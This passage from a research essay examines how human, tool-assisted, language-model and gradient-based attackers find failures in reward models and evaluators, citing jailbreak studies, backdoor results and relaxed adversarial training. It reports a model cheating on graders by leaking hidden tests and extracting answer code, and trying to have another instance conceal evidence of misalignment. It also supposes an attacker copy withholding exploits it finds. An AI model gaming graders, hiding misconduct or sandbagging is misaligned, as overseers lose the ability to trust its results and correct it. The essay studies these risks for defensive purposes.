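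More than half of the 347 automated cases also included work by hand. These mixed cases succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for purely automated ones. Many people may have turned to automation only after getting stuck, so the gap does not show that work by hand made automation less successful.

When people working by hand succeeded, they were usually faster, with a median time of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 minutes for automated solutions. The paper describes this as 5.2 times faster, but the ratio of its medians is nearly 8. Quick solutions mostly come from easy challenges, so neither ratio measures how much time a person would save on a hard one.

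The researchers work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and has a commercial interest in automated red teaming. Their paper reports the rates for every challenge and discusses the selection problem, which makes its conclusions easier to check. But its main comparison is between different groups of people, not between people and programs working under the same conditions.

### Why both results can be true

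The results agree if an automated attacker beats most individuals but loses to the best result from a large crowd. The competition supports both parts, because the search beat two of the three people who attempted every scenario, and the crowd as a whole broke them all.

The Crucible data also support this. If a challenge counts as broken when at least one person breaks it, users working by hand broke 28 of the 30 challenges and users with automation broke 29. Automation's advantage of 22 percentage points shrinks to one challenge. Most challenges had far more manual users, so some of them succeeded even where the typical user failed.

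A developer collecting failure cases has to decide which comparison best matches their budget. They should not expect 20 contractors to match the best result from 500 contestants, or one run of an automated search to find everything that 20 runs would.

Comparisons of finished prompts are less informative about people's ability to find failures, because the writers can't revise their prompts after each failed attempt, as the contestants could. *AutoRed* (2025) reports that human-written prompts generally succeeded less than 10% of the time against its targets, well below the rate for its own generated prompts.

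### Attack ideas from people and machines

A language model can search with ideas that people supply or come up with its own. In *AutoRedTeamer*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the difference with a system that attacks chatbots by choosing and combining methods from a library. The library started with four methods from people. A language-model agent then added eight more by reading recent research papers, proposing methods, writing the code for them and keeping those that passed a test.

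The researchers ran the system on Llama 3.1 70B with 240 harmful requests from a standard test.

| Methods in the library | Requests on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| From people only | 75% |
| Proposed by the agent only | 78% |
| Both | 82% |

The paper's text gives 86% for the combined library, but two of its tables and another passage give 82%, so 86% is probably a mistake. At 82%, combining the libraries adds only 4 percentage points over the agent's methods alone, or about 10 requests out of 240.

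The labels also exaggerate the difference between the two libraries. The agent took many of its methods directly from papers written by people, and created others by combining ideas from them. One of the four methods "from people" uses a language model to refine its prompts. The agent's library was also twice as large. The experiment shows that a machine can turn published research into working attacks, which saves a lot of labour, but it provides little evidence about whether machines find kinds of failure that no person has described.

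The same paper shows that the average number of language model calls an attack needs per request depends on how many requests it has to cover. Some methods need thousands of calls before they can attack anything, then very few for each request. The first three columns of numbers below are the paper's results on Llama 3.1 70B, and the last two spread the preparation calls over 240 and 10,000 requests.

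| Method | Success rate | Calls to prepare | Calls per request | Total per request, for 240 | Total per request, for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRedTeamer | 82% | 82 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67% | 60,000 | 8 | 258 | 14 |
| PAIR | 60% | 0 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| TAP | 60% | 0 | 762 | 762 | 762 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 18% | 6,000 | 4 | 29 | 5 |

AutoDAN-Turbo costs about ten times as much as PAIR for 240 requests, but about half as much for 10,000. The ranking by success rate also changes with the target model. Zhou and colleagues say their system had the highest success rate on all four models they tested, but on GPT-4o it succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 76% for AutoDAN-Turbo.

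In the tests on reward models, the trained attacker of Bukharin and colleagues made 4 attempts per prompt and submitted the best, while the older rewriting methods got 50. The older methods did much worse despite having more attempts, although the count of 4 leaves out the attacker's training.

### Training on one source and testing on another

None of these comparisons shows which source's data would make an evaluator most robust. To find out, a researcher would give each source the same budget, train a separate copy of the evaluator on the failures each source found, and attack every copy with all four sources. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have made this comparison, though it is the one most directly relevant to a developer choosing a source.

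The closest experiments use language models to attack chatbots. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,024 attacks from each of several attackers, trained a separate copy of a small chatbot to refuse each set, and attacked the copies again. Two of the attackers were generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to write each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. If one attack earns a reward of 0.30 and another 0.25, a GFlowNet should write them in a ratio of 6 to 5, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would tend to stop writing the second.

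The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. Stable-GFlowNet is the paper's own attacker, and Jailbreak-R1 is a larger model that other researchers had already trained with reinforcement learning.

| Attacker | Untrained chatbot | Trained on GFlowNet | Trained on Jailbreak-R1 | Trained on Rainbow Teaming | Trained on Stable-GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 4.7% | 19.9% | 64.1% | under 0.1% |
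| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 22.5% | 56.3% | 83.2% | 0.8% |

Each copy of the chatbot resisted the attacker whose data it had trained on, but that resistance did not reliably extend to other attackers. Training on Rainbow Teaming's attacks reduced that method's success rate from 66.1% to 1.8%, but Stable-GFlowNet still succeeded 83.2% of the time. A developer who retested the chatbot only with Rainbow Teaming would have concluded it was nearly safe.

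Diversity alone doesn't explain which training data protected best. The researchers grouped successful attacks by similarity and counted about 75 groups for Jailbreak-R1 and about 18 for the ordinary GFlowNet. Yet the GFlowNet's attacks gave much better protection against Stable-GFlowNet, possibly because the two GFlowNet attackers work in similar ways and so find similar attacks. If so, training data protects best against attackers that resemble its source, and a test with a closely related attacker will make the protection look broader than it is.

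Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found a similar imbalance in *Active Attacks*. They repeatedly trained the chatbot to refuse the attacks collected so far, then restarted the attacker from its original weights. Their attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against a chatbot trained on ordinary GFlowNet attacks, while GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against a chatbot trained on theirs. In Tava's experiment, where the attacker kept its weights throughout, retraining the target only delayed the attacker's narrowing. The method of Yun and colleagues may have worked better because restarting the attacker erases what it has learned.

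The restarts also added little time. Training the attacker took 22 hours and 34 minutes, and repeatedly retraining the small target added 1 hour and 18 minutes. The researchers then used prompts collected against a chatbot with 1.5 billion parameters to train nine others with up to 70 billion. On average, each of the nine resisted at least 97% of attacks from the methods tested. When they were trained on prompts from the ordinary GFlowNet instead, their averages ranged from 56% to nearly 100%.

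These results may not carry over to evaluators. A chatbot can resist every attack by refusing everything, but an evaluator that rejected everything would be useless. The six general tests that Yun and colleagues used to check for side effects don't measure refusals of harmless requests. Neither study used attacks from people or gradient methods, so the results can't show whether training on attacks from people would protect against attacks from language models, or the reverse.

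Experiments on evaluators have so far tested whether training on one attack protects against another only within a narrower range of attacks. Tamber and colleagues trained reward models on several automatic attacks and found that training against inserted sentences gave little protection against edits. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) trained detectors of machine-written text on one paraphrasing model's attacks and tested them on another's. Performance fell, but the detectors still separated the classes well, scoring above 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It probably helped that both attackers were language models that paraphrased text.

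Image researchers have made the comparison more systematically. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) trained a detector on one of eight kinds of attack at a time and tested it on the others. Trained on one simple gradient attack, the detector averaged 99.80% accuracy on other gradient attacks. Some pairings of training and test attacks did noticeably worse, even among these closely related methods.

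Developers often combine sources without comparing them. The training set in *JavelinGuard* (2025) has about 120,000 examples from public collections, automatic changes to prompts, language-model attackers and human annotators. The annotators concentrated on borderline cases that tend to cause false alarms, so they supplied a different kind of example than the programs did. If a classifier trained on such a mixture does well, its performance doesn't show which source was responsible.

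*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes safety classifiers that were built and tested with different sources. The team built them with synthetic data and automated red teaming, then recruited people through a bug-bounty platform to attack the system. This is a better test than repeating the automated attacks, but it doesn't show how the classifiers would have done if people had also supplied training data.

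### How much does a source have left to find?

A developer who has only one source can still estimate how close it is to running out of new kinds of failure. Suppose it has produced 500 valid failure cases, and 60 of them are the only example of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next case will be of a new kind as

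P(new kind) ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (total cases) = 60 / 500 = 12%

This is because a case picked at random from the 500 has a 60/500 chance of being one of the 60 single examples, whose kinds don't appear among the other 499 cases. The next case the source finds is in nearly the same position, so the chance that its kind is new is also about 60/500.

At that rate, another 100 cases would reveal at most about 12 new kinds of failure, because the chance of finding a new kind falls as the source finds more of them. If each case costs $10, a developer would pay at least $83 per new kind.

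We can roughly do this calculation using the numbers of groups of similar successes that Kwon and colleagues reported. There can't be more single-member groups than groups in total, so dividing the total number of groups by the number of successes gives an upper limit.

| Attacker | Successes out of 1,024 | Groups of similar attacks | Chance that the next success starts a new group |
|---|---|---|---|
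| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 939 | 3 | At most 0.3% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 677 | 33 | At most 5% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 948 | 134 | At most 14% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 75 | Close to 100% |

Stable-GFlowNet found the most groups in 1,024 attempts. Jailbreak-R1 rarely succeeded, but almost all of its successes were different from one another, so it might have found more groups than Stable-GFlowNet with many more attempts. A count of distinct attacks is therefore misleading without the number of successes, because an attacker that rarely succeeds will look less diverse than it is.

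The estimate assumes that the source keeps searching in the same way, which is no longer true once a contractor finds a profitable trick and repeats it. It also assumes that the target doesn't change, but retraining the evaluator changes it. The result also depends on how finely someone divides failures into kinds. If "too long" and "too repetitive" count as one kind, fewer kinds will usually have only one example, and the search will look closer to complete.

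More importantly, the estimate doesn't cover failures that the source cannot reach. Source A in the earlier invented example had hundreds of cases of each kind of failure it reached. Because no kind appeared only once, its Good-Turing estimate would be zero. That would be correct for Source A, which had nothing new to find, but a developer could easily mistake it for evidence that the reward model had no other failures.

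Some of the failures that one source misses can be found only with a different source. For instance, many of the phrases that Perez and colleagues linked to offensive replies never appeared in the data from people, so counting within that data couldn't have revealed them. Two sources can also miss the same failures, so even a complete overlap between them wouldn't prove that there were none left to find.

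### The four sources compared

The figures below describe each source but can't be used to rank them, because they come from different targets and different years. Effort is also measured in different units, with some figures in minutes of a person's time and others in computation.

| | Unaided people | People with tools | Language-model attackers | Gradient-based search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Dinan and colleagues showed workers only the target's verdict | Ziegler and colleagues used scores for the menu of replacement words and weights for saliency | Bukharin and colleagues used scores from the target and a comparison model | Zou and colleagues used the target's weights |
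| Cost | Ziegler and colleagues measured 20 minutes per case on their original classifier and 44 on the final one | Ziegler and colleagues measured 13 minutes on the original classifier and 26 on the final one | Bukharin and colleagues needed 448 extra processor-hours for two rounds of attacks and retraining | Zou and colleagues used 256,000 evaluations for one 20-token string |
| Validity | Nie and colleagues had other people confirm 49% to 62% of claimed failures | Ziegler and colleagues' labellers judged 79% of rewrites in the training set injurious | Bukharin and colleagues had people confirm 79% to 100% of attacks on three reward models | Ebrahimi and colleagues found that people read edited news stories almost as accurately as the originals; unknown for strings added to a reward model's input |
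| Diversity | Ganguli and colleagues got about 80% of their attacks from about 50 of 324 people | Unknown; Ziegler reported that contractors relied on a few strategies | Beutel and colleagues found that training only for success removed over 90% of diversity | Unknown across separate searches; one string from Zou and colleagues worked on 84% of new requests |
| Typical blind spot | Ganguli and colleagues saw no requests for harmful code in nearly 39,000 attacks | Ziegler and colleagues' contractors produced few blatant failures, though a researcher later built one in about 40 minutes | Bukharin and colleagues could not find errors that the target shared with the comparison model | Tiwari and colleagues' search added tokens to flawed solutions, so it could not find the high score for leaving the mathematics out |

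## Can today's attackers find what a stronger policy would find?

Retraining on failure cases fixes the failures that attackers found, along with any others similar enough for the evaluator to generalise to. But the evaluator's safety depends on a different set, the failures that a policy can reach when it trains on the evaluator's score. An evaluator may have thousands of harmless flaws that no policy will ever come across, but a single flaw that the policy can reach and the attackers can't may ruin a training run.

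A policy finds a failure in the evaluator if it produces the wrongly rewarded output often enough for the reward to reinforce it, so a more capable policy can find more failures. For example, a policy that can't write working programs can't write one that works and also contains a hidden security hole. An unchanged evaluator that was safe to use with last year's policy may therefore be unsafe with this year's.

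### Missing a rare failure

Suppose an attacker produces a particular failure once in a million tries, on average. If the tries are independent, the chance of missing it in 100,000 tries is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

If a failure turns up about once in a million tries, an attacker would need about 3 million tries for a 95% chance of finding it. If the evaluator has 1,000 different failures that are each this rare, 100,000 tries will find about 95 of them.

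A policy may produce the failure just as rarely when its training begins, but training makes high-scoring responses more common. When a developer maximises a score minus a KL penalty, the best possible policy gives each response y a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

where π₀ is the starting model and β is the price of drifting away from it. Let β be 0.1, and let the failure score 1.4 points more than every other response, all of which score the same. The exponential then multiplies the failure's odds by e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. The starting model would write this response once in a million tries, but the optimised policy writes it 55% of the time.

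Real training may stop well short of this optimum, and the policy has to write the failing response at least once before the reward can reinforce it. Suppose the failure needs three unusual features, each of which appears independently in one response in 100. All three will appear together about once in a million responses, so a run that draws a million relevant responses has a 63% chance of including the failure. But if each feature raises the score a little by itself, the policy can learn them one at a time, and it will come across each one within a few hundred tries. An attacker that trains on the evaluator's score can also learn them this way, but one that never learns from its results has to find all three at once.

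A clean test record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, considers a model that has behaved acceptably in every one of m tests. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in the next n uses is

n / (m + n + 1)

After 100,000 tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over the next 1,000 uses and 91% over the next million. This calculation starts by assuming that all failure rates are equally likely, which Hubinger considers conservative because developers usually have some reason to expect failures to be rare. But it also assumes that the uses come from the same distribution as the tests. Training a policy breaks that assumption by moving the outputs toward whatever the evaluator overrates, which makes failures more likely than the calculation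 predicts.

### The capability gap

More tries help only if the attacker can produce the failure, which may depend on how capable it is. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how the success of attacks on chatbots depends on the difference in ability between attacker and target. They tested more than 600 pairs of models, using four published methods in which one language model tries to get another to comply with a harmful request. They first trained the 22 attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples so that these models wouldn't refuse to take part. The 29 targets included several leading models of early 2025.

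Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 requests, and a separate model judged which attempts had worked. The researchers measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its exam score. The highest success rate any attacker reached against a target fell slowly as the target's score approached 0.62, the strongest attacker's score, and quickly above that.

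To describe the pattern with one curve, the researchers defined the capability gap as

δ = logit(a) − logit(t)

where a and t are the attacker's and target's exam scores and logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) ). A positive gap means that the attacker is more capable. They then fitted a line for each target, and the median line was

logit(success rate) = 1.73δ − 0.79

The success rate here is the share of requests on which the attacker's best method worked at least once. When attacker and target are equally capable, δ is 0 and the predicted rate is 31%.

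The researchers used this line to forecast how well a human attacker would do against future models, assuming the attacker would score 0.898 on the exam. The table applies the formula to five possible targets.

| Target's exam score | Capability gap | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 1.69 | 89% |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 64% |
| 0.898 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.95 | −0.77 | 11% |
| 0.99 | −2.42 | 0.7% |

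No people took part in the experiment, so the forecast depends on whether models using these four methods attack the way people do. Panfilov and colleagues point out that people reuse tricks that worked on earlier requests, which the methods they tested don't do. The forecast is also very sensitive to small changes in score near the top of the exam. A rise from 0.95 to 0.99, or four more correct answers per hundred, cuts the predicted success rate by a factor of about 15.

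Four early Llama models were much harder to break than the curve predicts, though later Llama models were back on the general trend. The researchers suggest that three of the four refused too readily and that the other had gone through adversarial training. Safety training can therefore make a model more robust than expected from its general ability, at least against familiar attacks.

### From chatbots to evaluators

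An evaluator has to be fast, so developers often make it smaller and less capable than the policy it scores. Purely as an illustration, suppose that the same curve holds for evaluators, that the evaluator and the attacker both score 0.62 on the exam, and that the policy scores 0.898. The attacker would succeed on 31% of requests and the policy on 89%, so on at least 58% of requests the policy would find a failure where the attacker found none.

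There are good reasons not to take these numbers literally. An attack on a chatbot has to overcome the chatbot's training to refuse, and the best attackers in the study tended to do well on the exam's social-science sections, such as psychology. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that persuasion is part of the skill, but an attacker doesn't need persuasion to exploit a reward model that overrates responses with missing punctuation.

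Training an attacker can also matter more than its general ability. An 8-billion-parameter attacker trained by Bukharin and colleagues found failures in a reward model more than 40 times its size. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not capture weak models trained into strong attackers, but add that such attackers often do poorly against newer targets. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR AI, argues that machine-learning systems are exploitable by default. In support of this view, weaker programs have beaten superhuman Go agents by exploiting specific blind spots.

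A weak attacker that can break a strong evaluator may still miss failures that a strong policy would find. Bukharin and colleagues' attacker found gibberish and repeated prompts, which is little evidence of whether the same reward model would accept a subtly false proof. Panfilov and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded, but not whether stronger attackers succeeded in different ways. A weak attacker with a large budget could replace stronger ones only if they mostly find the same failures more often, rather than new kinds.

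One could test this by hardening an evaluator with a weak attacker's failure cases, then training increasingly capable policies against it. Juneja and colleagues came close to this test. They hardened a reward model with an 8-billion-parameter attacker, and it also worked well for training a 12-billion-parameter policy. However, their problems had known answers, and the size difference was small compared with those people worry about with future systems.

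### Can an attacker know better than the evaluator?

Ziegler and colleagues' objection to using a second model as the judge also applies to attackers. If an attacking model could judge cases more accurately than the best evaluator, the developer could use it to build a better evaluator. So once the developer has built the best evaluator they can, they shouldn't count on any of their models to identify its mistakes.

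This argument does not apply to a reference judge that is too slow to serve as the evaluator, but only until the policy finds errors that the judge and the evaluator share.

The argument's weak point is its idea of knowing better, because an attacker can be less accurate than the evaluator overall and still be right about some of the outputs the evaluator gets wrong. Suppose the evaluator judges 95% of a set of outputs correctly, and the attacker judges 85% of the same outputs correctly, including half of those the evaluator gets wrong.

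| | Attacker right | Attacker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator right | 82.5% | 12.5% |
| Evaluator wrong | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The attacker would make a bad evaluator, since its error rate is 15% against the evaluator's 5%, but it can still help people find the evaluator's errors. The two disagree on 15% of outputs, and if people check those, one check in six will reveal an error by the evaluator, compared with one in 20 if they check outputs at random. Like Adv-RM, this method misses errors that the two share, so it can find only half of the evaluator's errors.

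An attacker can also find failures without any ability to judge quality, by producing many outputs, keeping those with high scores, and leaving someone else to judge which are failures. Ziegler and colleagues' argument allows using such an attacker to search, but not relying on it to label what it finds.

Adversarial training is one way to train an evaluator on the failures an attacker can find. The argument applies once the available attackers can no longer find failures that would improve the evaluator. The danger is that the policy may keep improving after that point and find failures that none of those attackers could.

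### Help that doesn't depend on knowing better

Extra search can partly make up for a lack of ability. Panfilov and colleagues cite earlier work in which success followed a power law in the number of attempts, and another study in which extra computation helped attackers more than it helped defenders who spent it on adversarial training. More search helps a developer find failures, but it also helps the policy, whose training is itself a large search. If the policy draws 20 million responses in training and the attacker draws 100,000, the policy has 200 times as many chances to find each failure that both produce at the same rate.

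Gradient search has access to the evaluator's weights, an advantage the policy normally lacks. But it mostly finds unreadable strings, so it may miss the failures in fluent text that a strong policy is most likely to find.

No search is guaranteed to find every failure. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* (2022) describes how someone could use digital signatures to alter a model so that it misbehaves on secretly chosen inputs. A person who can only query the original and altered models has no feasible way to find even one input on which the two differ. A different method, which works for one family of models, keeps the backdoor hidden even from someone who searches with a full description of the network and its training data.

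These results concern deliberate sabotage, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a well-hidden flaw by accident. A policy that didn't know the secret couldn't feasibly find the inputs either. The failures to worry about are hidden less well, so a strong policy can find them but the available attackers can't. The proofs don't show how common those failures are.

If people confirm each failure, the attacker doesn't need to understand what it has found. Ziegler and colleagues assume that, during training, some oversight process can detect a catastrophe in any new example. This is reasonable for injuries in short stories, but less so as the policy improves, because more of its high-scoring failures will be outputs that people also misjudge. According to the FAR AI essay, an AI system in training may learn to trick the person who corrects it. If that happens, the developer would add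 the bad output to the training data as a good one, and retraining would make the evaluator worse.

Planted flaws avoid this problem because their labels are correct even if no reviewer could have spotted the flaws. A capable model could plant subtler errors in its own proofs or programs than a contractor could, which would let the developer use the model's ability without asking it to judge anything. These errors may still differ from the ones a policy would learn to make to get a high score.

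### Describing failures that nobody can construct

Some failures occur only in situations that an attacker can describe but not create. Hubinger gives an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a very large number that is the product of two primes, which nobody has published. A model could behave well until it sees those primes in its input. The model can easily check whether two numbers multiply to RSA-2048, but an attacker would have to factor it to trigger the bad behaviour. Adversarial training would not find this failure, and the model would misbehave once somebody published the primes and they appeared in its input.

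The example is artificial, but more ordinary conditions could work the same way. For instance, a model might misbehave only after a certain date if it had learned that its training data always came from before that date.

Christiano proposes making the attacker's task easier by letting it describe an input instead of producing one. Such a description, called a pseudo-input, might be "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer judges whether the model would behave unacceptably in that situation, and training penalises the model if it would. For this to work, the attacker must be able to easily find a description that reveals unacceptable behaviour whenever one exists, and the model must be able to behave well under every description without too much difficulty.

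Hubinger's version, relaxed adversarial training, weights each description by how likely the situation is. For a description α, the penalty is approximately

max over α of P(α) × P(unacceptable behaviour | α)

where P(α) is the chance that the situation occurs in deployment. Applied to an evaluator of computer code, with invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Description | Chance that it occurs | Chance that the evaluator fails | Product |
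|---|---|---|---|
| A program in a rarely used language | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| A program with a security hole that no current expert would recognise | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.00009 |
| A program that the evaluator wrongly approves | unknown | 1 | unknown |

The security hole gets less weight than the rare language because it is much less likely to occur. But when an evaluator is used to train a policy, that likelihood can change. A policy that learns to write programs with such holes will make them common, so the weights have to reflect what the policy will do after training.

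Another difficulty is that the description in the last row is true of every failure. The attacker needs no insight to give it, so all the difficulty lies in estimating how often it applies. Hubinger acknowledges that his version moves much of the difficulty from the attacker to these estimates. The overseer has to assign accurate probabilities to behaviour in situations that it can't sample.

Hubinger's answer is transparency, which means understanding a model's workings well enough to predict what it would do in a situation nobody can construct. Developers might achieve this by inspecting a finished model, rewarding a model during training for being easy to understand, or choosing an architecture that is easier to inspect. He says his approach has little chance of working if no adequate transparency method exists. That is a serious limitation, because a developer who understood an evaluator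 that well might be able to find many of its failures without an attacker.

The proposal also may not cover most of the known failures of reward models, which are honest mistakes. Hubinger counts such mistakes as acceptable because he is concerned with models that pursue the wrong goal or deceive their overseers. But a policy can still exploit an honest mistake, such as rewarding repeated prompts. A developer could define every wrong score as unacceptable, but avoiding all of them would be far harder than avoiding deliberate misconduct, and Christiano's hope depends on acceptable behaviour being fairly easy to achieve.

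Latent adversarial training is a practical method related to these ideas. It changes a model's activations, and such a change can stand in for an input that nobody has written. But it explores only small changes around known examples, so it has no obvious way to represent an unfamiliar situation such as the RSA-2048 case.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has a more ambitious goal. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that ARC hopes eventually to describe the algorithms inside a model during training, flag deception and reward hacking, and train the model against them. The plan also requires a well-defined function that scores how good outputs are, though this function may be too slow to use in practice. Researchers would therefore still have to specify what counts as a good output, even if they understood how the model works.

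### What strong models do to graders

By June 2026, strong models were exploiting weaknesses in the systems that graded their work. METR (2026), which tests AI models' abilities, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* (2026).

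METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In some cases, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another case, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

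| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so a few attempts could change the result greatly. The model therefore need not have cheated on most tasks to produce this range. Still, anyone who trusted the automatic grader would have got an estimate more than 20 times as high as the one from METR's usual method.

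OpenAI also acknowledges in the model's documentation that the model cheated on tasks, as Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. The agent that overwhelmed its judge with complex code in the *Gaia2* experiments did so during ordinary training, and nobody had set out to build an attacker in either case.

METR tested a finished model, so its results don't show whether training had rewarded the same tricks. METR also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Still, most attack methods used on evaluators would have missed these exploits. An attacker that only writes responses for a reward model can't find a way to read hidden tests, because it has no program to submit and no test environment to probe. An evaluator for a policy that will use tools therefore needs to be tested by attackers with the same tools.

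### The policy as its own attacker

The most direct way to find the failures a policy would find is to train a copy of it against the evaluator. The developer freezes the evaluator and trains the copy in isolation, for longer than they plan to train the real policy. A reference judge then reviews the copy's highest-scoring outputs, and the developer retrains the evaluator on the confirmed failures. After training the real policy for a limited period, the developer makes a new copy and repeats the process.

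A copy of the policy starts with the same abilities, tools and habits as the policy, and it produces outputs that the policy could plausibly write. Of the attackers discussed so far, it comes closest to searching the set of failures that the policy would find.

A copy of the policy trained only on the evaluator's score is an inefficient attacker, since Bukharin and colleagues' dedicated attacker produced confirmed failures far more often than overtrained policies did. A developer could give the copy the dedicated attacker's reward, but that reward favours crude failures. The fewer failures found by training only on the score may be more useful than a larger number that the policy would never reach.

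A single copy may also miss an exploit by chance. In Li and colleagues' experiments, policies learned to exploit one judge in 5 of 10 runs. At that rate, there is a 25% chance that a single copy misses the exploit and the real policy finds it. With three copies, the chance falls to about 6%, but the developer has to pay for three extra training runs.

The evaluator must also keep up with the policy. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns that a system in training may exploit a reward model faster than people can correct it. A developer can slow or pause the policy's training while people review the outputs. This takes extra time and works only while the reviewers can still recognise the failures.

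Hubinger describes a related difficulty, the recursion problem. If a model that helps to oversee itself has already gone wrong, its oversight may be wrong too. He suggests using an older version that the developers still trust. They could save the model regularly, have the trusted version search the saved copies for the point where unacceptable behaviour began, and retrain from just before it. With 1,000 saved copies, a search that halves the range each time needs about ten checks, provided the behaviour persists once it appears. The older version must still recognise a problem in its more capable successor, so the capability gap remains a difficulty.

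A capable copy might also withhold some of the weaknesses it finds when the developer asks it to list them. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because a copy that holds back earns less reward. But training can reinforce only the attacks that the copy tries. Suppose it would normally try an exploit once in 1,000 attempts, but holds back and tries it only once in 10 million. In 100,000 attempts, the expected number of discoveries falls from 100 to 0.01, so the developer would almost certainly see the same result as if the weakness didn't exist.

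There is no direct evidence that a model has done this to protect an exploit of its own evaluator, but METR's report gives some reason for concern. According to the report, the incidents OpenAI disclosed included attempts to instruct another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR also saw the model reasoning about being in an evaluation.

METR nevertheless found it reassuring that this misbehaviour was so overt, because that suggests OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. It gives some credit to OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training would have pushed the model to hide its intentions. METR says it might worry more if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model could have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review didn't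 change its conclusions.

The same concern applies when a developer keeps retraining a policy on the exploits it reveals. The policy may stop exploiting the evaluator, or it may learn to exploit it only in ways the reference judge misses. The developer can't tell which has happened by looking only at outputs the judge approved.

A developer could check whether the copy withholds weaknesses it finds by giving it an evaluator with 50 planted ones. If the copy reports 48, it can probably find others like them and would report them. If it reports only 10, it may be withholding the rest or may not be good enough to find them. Training another copy from an earlier, trusted version could help distinguish these explanations. If that weaker model reported more, lack of ability would be an unlikely explanation for the first copy's result. But a copy that could recognise the planted weaknesses might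 report all 50 and still withhold a real one.
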